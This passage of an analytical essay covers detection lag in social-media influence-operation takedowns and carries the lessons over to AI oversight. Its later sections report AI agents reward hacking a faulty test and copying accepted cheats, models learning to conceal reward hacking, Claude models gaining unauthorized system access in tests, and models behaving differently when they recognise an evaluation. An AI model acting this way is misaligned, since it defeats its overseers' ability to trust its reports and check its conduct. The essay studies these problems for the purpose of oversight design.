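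The Stanford researchers acknowledge that X and TikTok may have disagreed with Meta's findings, been unable to confirm them, or responded in ways outsiders couldn't see. But X had also stopped taking part in much of the industry's cooperation. According to The Washington Post, it had sent nobody to the companies' biweekly meetings on influence operations for months. The FBI had also stopped sharing information about foreign campaigns with social media companies, according to a November 2023 NBC report cited by Lawfare.

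Some companies still share leads privately. Meta told OpenAI about the Russian network aimed at Africa, and OpenAI removed the operators from its services. In 2026, information from OpenAI led Meta to the International Burke Institute's 24 accounts and Pages. Neither company gives the date of the tip, so the lag can't be calculated.

### Less frequent reports, fewer data

In 2018, Facebook announced removals on the day it made them. Meta published reports nearly every month from early 2020 to January 2022, according to its own list, but they became less frequent even before the company moved to half-yearly publication. The networks Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025 became public on 11 March 2026 (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026), 10 to 23 weeks after their removal.

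Meta's newer reports contain longer case studies, and the company says the slower schedule allows deeper analysis. But the reports have become less useful for measuring detection lag. The March 2026 report gives start dates for four of the operations it describes, while the August report gives none for its nine shorter case studies. Meta still offers vetted researchers an archive of content from the networks it removes.

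X has released much less. It disclosed a Chinese network in August 2026 but released no dataset, and researchers still depend on data the company published when it was Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), for example, uses 26 archived campaigns from 16 countries.

European law may restore some access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The dates when accounts were created, detected and removed would be enough to measure the defender's delays. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

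### Dismantled capacity or an end to censorship?

DiResta, who helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory's work on elections, argued in September 2026 that the United States had dismantled the system that checked such disclosures. Under that system, platforms found and removed the networks, then gave the data to outsiders, who examined what the accounts had done, whether the attribution was sound and whether anyone had noticed them. The Observatory published more than 70 of these analyses between 2019 and 2024.

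In her main example, Twitter released data on 26 October 2022 about six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms, and the Observatory and DFRLab published their analysis six days later. They found that 84% of the networks' 705,864 tweets had received no likes. After X's announcement in 2026, by contrast, outsiders could not establish what most of the accounts had been doing.

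DiResta blames the Observatory's closure on a political campaign that recast contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship conspiracy. She writes that the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which was supposed to counter foreign propaganda, also lost its funding.

Opponents argue that US officials, whom the Constitution bars from suppressing lawful speech, can get the same result by passing complaints to a university that forwards them to a platform. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called this "censorship-by-proxy" and released internal documents that she said showed the Center's heavy involvement during the 2020 election. A platform may find it hard to ignore even a politely worded tip if it originated with a government that can regulate the platform. The deleted protest event also shows that action against a foreign network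 can silence Americans.

DiResta replies that the Center sent the Observatory's election project 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The project forwarded nine, platforms ignored some of what it sent them, and no tip asked for a removal. She is defending her own work, but she links to the full documents. These numbers make the charge of large-scale censorship look weak, at least for this channel. Whether a foreign-affairs agency should have been sending tips about posts on a US election is a separate question.

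Her claim that the closures slowed the defenders is harder to establish. She finds it remarkable that X's announcement came nearly three months after OpenAI's report on what looks like the same Chinese operation, but those are publication dates. The posts Linvill recovered all dated from January, so X may have removed those accounts well before OpenAI's report. X was also slow to act on Meta's list in 2023, while the Observatory was still operating. The change of ownership at X explains that delay better than the closures do.

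The loss of outside checking is clearer, and the two sides disagree about it less than they sound. Rogers welcomed X's announcement as a turn toward "counterspeech and exposure", which DiResta says the Observatory was already doing. Five days after Rogers released the documents, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyze foreign propaganda and map networks of bots.

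## What the measured times imply for oversight systems

The defender's delays and the operator's evasion time together determine how much of the time a detector works. In terms of the adversarial cycle that Stein and colleagues described, the share of time under the defender's control is

(defense + mutate) / (attack + detect + defense + mutate).

Suppose an operation runs for 30 days before the defender finds it, the defender takes 2 days to respond, and the operator needs 14 days to get past the response. The defender is in control for 14 of every 46 days, or about 30% of the time. The table shows how this share changes when one or more of these times are different.

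| Case | Days undetected | Days to respond | Days until evasion | Defender's share | Daily harm if harm grows (starting case = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 2 | 14 | 30% | 100 |
| Immediate response | 30 | 0 | 14 | 32% | 92 |
| Undetected time halved | 15 | 2 | 14 | 45% | 42 |
| Time until evasion tripled | 30 | 2 | 42 | 57% | 62 |
| Both of the last two | 15 | 2 | 42 | 71% | 22 |

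The share depends only on the ratio between the two sides' times. Either doubling the evasion time or halving the whole 32 days of the attacker's control would raise it to 47%. A defender who cares only about the share should therefore choose whichever takes fewer resources.

The last column assumes that the harm an operation does each day grows instead of staying constant. Daily harm rises in proportion to the time since the operation last got past the defender, as it might while the accounts gain followers, and falls back to zero each time the defender responds. This reverses the ranking, because halving the undetected time prevents more harm than tripling the evasion time, even though tripling the evasion time gives the defender more days of control.

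The formula assumes that one operator uses one method, which works fully in the attacker's phases and not at all in the defender's. It also assumes that the cycle repeats with the same average phase lengths. An operator active on several platforms may never lose all its reach. If a platform removes accounts once and doesn't keep the detector running, the formula needs the time it takes to replace the accounts instead of the time it takes to evade the detector. Merchants of fake Twitter accounts had partly restocked within two weeks of a mass suspension, with no live detector to evade.

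Real detection lags can also be much longer than 30 days. Facebook found the "Resisters" Pages after 16 months and removed them about two weeks later. If their operator had needed another 14 days to evade the new defenses, the defender's share would have been about 3%.

### When it pays to evade

The formula takes the evasion time as given, but some subjects never try to evade. Theorists have modeled the decision whether to evade since at least 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues introduced adversarial classification as a game between a classifier and an opponent who alters the examples it sees. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe early work of this kind as zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. They consider this a poor fit for many decisions about people, such as college admissions, where the college and a good student both benefit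 if the student is admitted.

In their own model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant may then alter his features at a cost. Contestant gets +1 if the classifier accepts him and −1 if it rejects him, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. He changes only if the cost is less than 2. More generally, a subject changes behavior when

gain from a better result > cost of the change.

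Jury knows this and can choose a classifier that still works after Contestant has responded. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which subjects who score 50 or more should pass. Because others can inflate their scores, Jury raises the passing score to 52. Subjects with honest scores of 50 or 51 now have to spend effort to reach 52. On a platform, the equivalent would be a busy but genuine user who has to post less to avoid looking like a bot.

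Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when these estimates were quite inaccurate and spammers gamed it only a little. The spam was real, but Hardt and colleagues modeled the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how actual spammers would react.

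They also proved that for some types of cost, no efficient method can come close to the best classifier unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). So a platform could know exactly what each evasion costs and still be unable to compute its best defense. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore examines whether Jury could instead improve a classifier through a series of small changes.

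Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a defender keeps retraining. Let θ stand for the settings of a detector and D(θ) for the population of accounts that results from using it. The detector's performative risk is its average error on that population:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Each retraining finds the best detector for accounts as they behave under the previous detector. If the process settles, the final detector is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining would return the same detector. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives a condition for this, ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly the population responds to a change in the detector, γ is the curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves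 the distance to the stable detector, and ten retrainings reduce it about a thousandfold.

The condition plausibly holds for some kinds of evasion. When Instagram's automation services cut their follows to just below a threshold, a slightly lower threshold would have led to slightly fewer follows. Moving to a different network is an abrupt change, so the guarantee may not cover it. A stable detector may also perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable detector is close to the best available under their conditions, but even the best may still miss most fake accounts if they have become hard to distinguish from real ones.

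None of these models specifies how long adaptation takes. The Contestant responds at once, and retraining proceeds in rounds of unspecified length. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same detector always produces the same population, no matter when a platform deploys it. But operators remember, so a detector that a platform brings back after a year may face people who already know how to get past it. Theory can help predict whether a subject will adapt, but the speed has to be measured.

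### Design rules and the evidence for them

A defender should re-test faster than subjects adapt. If checks happen every T days and always find the operation, a new method runs undetected for T/2 days on average. Checking every 60 days would produce the 30 undetected days in the starting case, and checking weekly would raise the defender's share from 30% to 72%. If each check finds the operation only with probability q, the average wait is

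T/q − T/2.

Weekly checks that succeed half the time leave an operation running for 10.5 days on average, and the share falls to 53%. Each check also has to include something new, because rerunning a detector that an operation has already evaded will not find it. Even without evasion, a fixed classifier loses accuracy over time.

Frequent checks can't make up for very fast evasion. If an operator needs one day to evade detection and the platform needs two days to respond, even perfect daily checks leave the platform in control only 29% of the time.

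Limiting feedback addresses this problem directly. On Instagram, services that got around blocked follows within a day did not react to delayed removal in six weeks (the 42 days in the table's tripled case). This is the best experimental evidence for any of the rules, although it comes from a few businesses selling fake engagement. Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models subjects who estimate an unpublished classifier from whatever examples they can collect. Secrecy is therefore better at delaying evasion than at preventing it, and it also disadvantages honest users.

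The payoff condition supports the advice to use features that are costly to change. It also shows that cost alone is not enough. Suppose a change of method costs c once and brings in g per day until the defender stops it t days later. It pays only if

g × t > c.

If the change costs €1,000 and brings in €50 a day, it has to last more than 20 days to turn a profit. In the starting case, it would last 32 days and earn €1,600. With the undetected time halved, it would last 17 days and earn €850, so a rational operator would not make it. Faster detection can thus discourage adaptations as well as shorten the time they work. Stein and colleagues similarly argued that fake accounts gain value over their lifetime, so catching them early reduces what an attacker can justify spending.

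The evidence for this rule is mixed. Accounts on VKontakte cost far more than accounts on X, but no study shows that operators on VKontakte therefore adapt more slowly. Spamouflage kept habits that were easy to change, apparently because it had little to gain from changing them. The calculation also fits a business better than a government that is willing to lose money.

A defender should keep some checks unannounced, because an operator who knows the date of a check can behave well that day. Checking each day with a probability of 1 in 30 takes about as much work as a scheduled check every 30 days, but operators can't tell which days are safe. The separate tracking signal in the Instagram experiment served a similar purpose. Acting on a hidden check reveals something about it, so the check stays useful only if the defender rarely acts on it or keeps it for measurement. None of the studies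 described so far compares announced and unannounced checks on the same operators.

Finally, a fall in detections is ambiguous. The expected number of detections is

number of violations × share that the detector finds.

Suppose a detector that finds 80% of violations normally catches 100 a month, and the number drops to 50. Violations may have fallen from 125 to about 63, or they may still be at 125 while the detector now finds only 40% of them. Planting known test cases would help distinguish these two cases, provided they resemble what real operators now do. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of separating changes that a model's own predictions cause from other changes in the data.

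A detector can also fail without an adversary. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks. During those months, the number of items the classifier flagged would have been no reason for reassurance.

### What carries over to AI systems

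AI developers also test for unwanted behavior before release and monitor for it afterward. The comparison with platforms depends on five conditions that affect how quickly a subject can adapt.

| | Platform adversaries | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Blocks, lost accounts and customers' complaints | Results within a task, and scores during training |
| Number of attempts | Limited by accounts, money and staff | Potentially hundreds of millions of sessions |
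| Memory between attempts | Lasts for years | Usually the current conversation and any saved notes, until the developer retrains the model |
| Motive | Income, orders or politics | Disputed, and shaped by training |
| Shared learning | Common suppliers, software and published methods | Shared records, and many copies of the same model |

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on feedback, memory and shared learning. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

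Only 7% of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. When they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% cheated if it included an accepted cheat and 4% if it included only honest work. One sentence of feedback could also have a large effect, even without an example to copy. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such feedback.

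In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. They could still learn the method from the record. By contrast, a platform that deletes a fake account usually removes its posts from view as well. The low rates of cheating with an empty record suggest that deleting rejected work would limit the spread of cheating better than labeling it.

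How long the effect of seeing an accepted cheat lasted depended on what the agents remembered. When the same conversation moved on to a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule there too, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds of the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Human operators remember tricks from one job to the next, so this drop to zero may not apply to them.

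These results measure how a bad example spreads, not how long evasion takes. The agents were passing a faulty test, with no detector to evade, and the experiments counted rounds instead of days. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But all the models had fixed weights, so a group's behavior can change between rounds without any retraining.

Training gives a model a different kind of feedback, which the developer controls. Vaid cites earlier experiments in which models penalized during training learned to conceal reward hacking. A monitor whose outputs are used in training plays a similar role to EvoBot's detector, which scored every draft.

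Rare failures are hard to find in advance because they may appear only after many attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. If a model did something harmful once in every 10 million sessions, a set that size would contain about 48 cases, while a test of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly contain none.

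Anthropic ran the larger search after its initial scan had missed an incident. During cybersecurity tests, its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which was not discovered until August or later. This detection lag of at least about seven months arose from an incomplete search, with no sign that the model had hidden anything. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

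Outside reviews take time too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far Anthropic's models were automating AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. A week later, people were discussing the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The review was out of date because the developer had replaced the models it assessed, not because any model had evaded it.

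The finding that applies most directly to oversight systems is that few detections can mean either few problems or poor detection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer doesn't want) was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the same number of detected problems will be less reassuring as models become more capable.

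Unannounced checks are also harder to arrange if a model can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely reports how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is.

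The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the difference came from better training or from the models recognizing the tests.

### The case against the analogy

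The people who run influence operations have budgets, employers and goals, and they adapt because losing accounts sets them back, whereas a trained model has no payroll or clients. Moody (2026), writing for Techdirt, calls talk of agents going "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though he also describes incidents in which agents impersonated people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written originally for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If most model failures are mistakes, evidence about determined adversaries may be of little use in predicting how often those failures will happen or how soon they will recur.

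Treating a cooperative system as an adversary could also do harm. Hiding feedback slows an operator who wants to evade detection, but it also prevents a model that would follow the rules from learning that it has broken one. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. The managers of Doppelganger would not be expected to respond to warnings this way. Even among the agents, warnings had much less effect once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated despite a warning.

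AI models also adapt at different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, whereas most agents running on several other models copied the cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

These objections are convincing about the measured times. Replacement times depend on account prices, stockpiles and staff, so Doppelganger's one-day replacement of its websites is not a sound basis for predicting how soon a model will get past a monitor.

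The objections have less force against the design rules, because adaptation doesn't require a motive. Strategic classification needs subjects who weigh benefits against drawbacks. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction instead makes assumptions about how smoothly the data shift in response to the classifier. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a check, it may pass either because its behavior has improved or because it has learned something peculiar to the check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell which has happened when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks.

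The two-classifier test for separating evasion from ordinary decay could be adapted to this problem. A developer would use one check to guide training and keep an equally accurate one out of training. If failures declined only on the first check, the model had probably learned to pass that check rather than to avoid the failures. The developer could repeat the comparison over successive models to measure how many versions it takes for a check to stop working.
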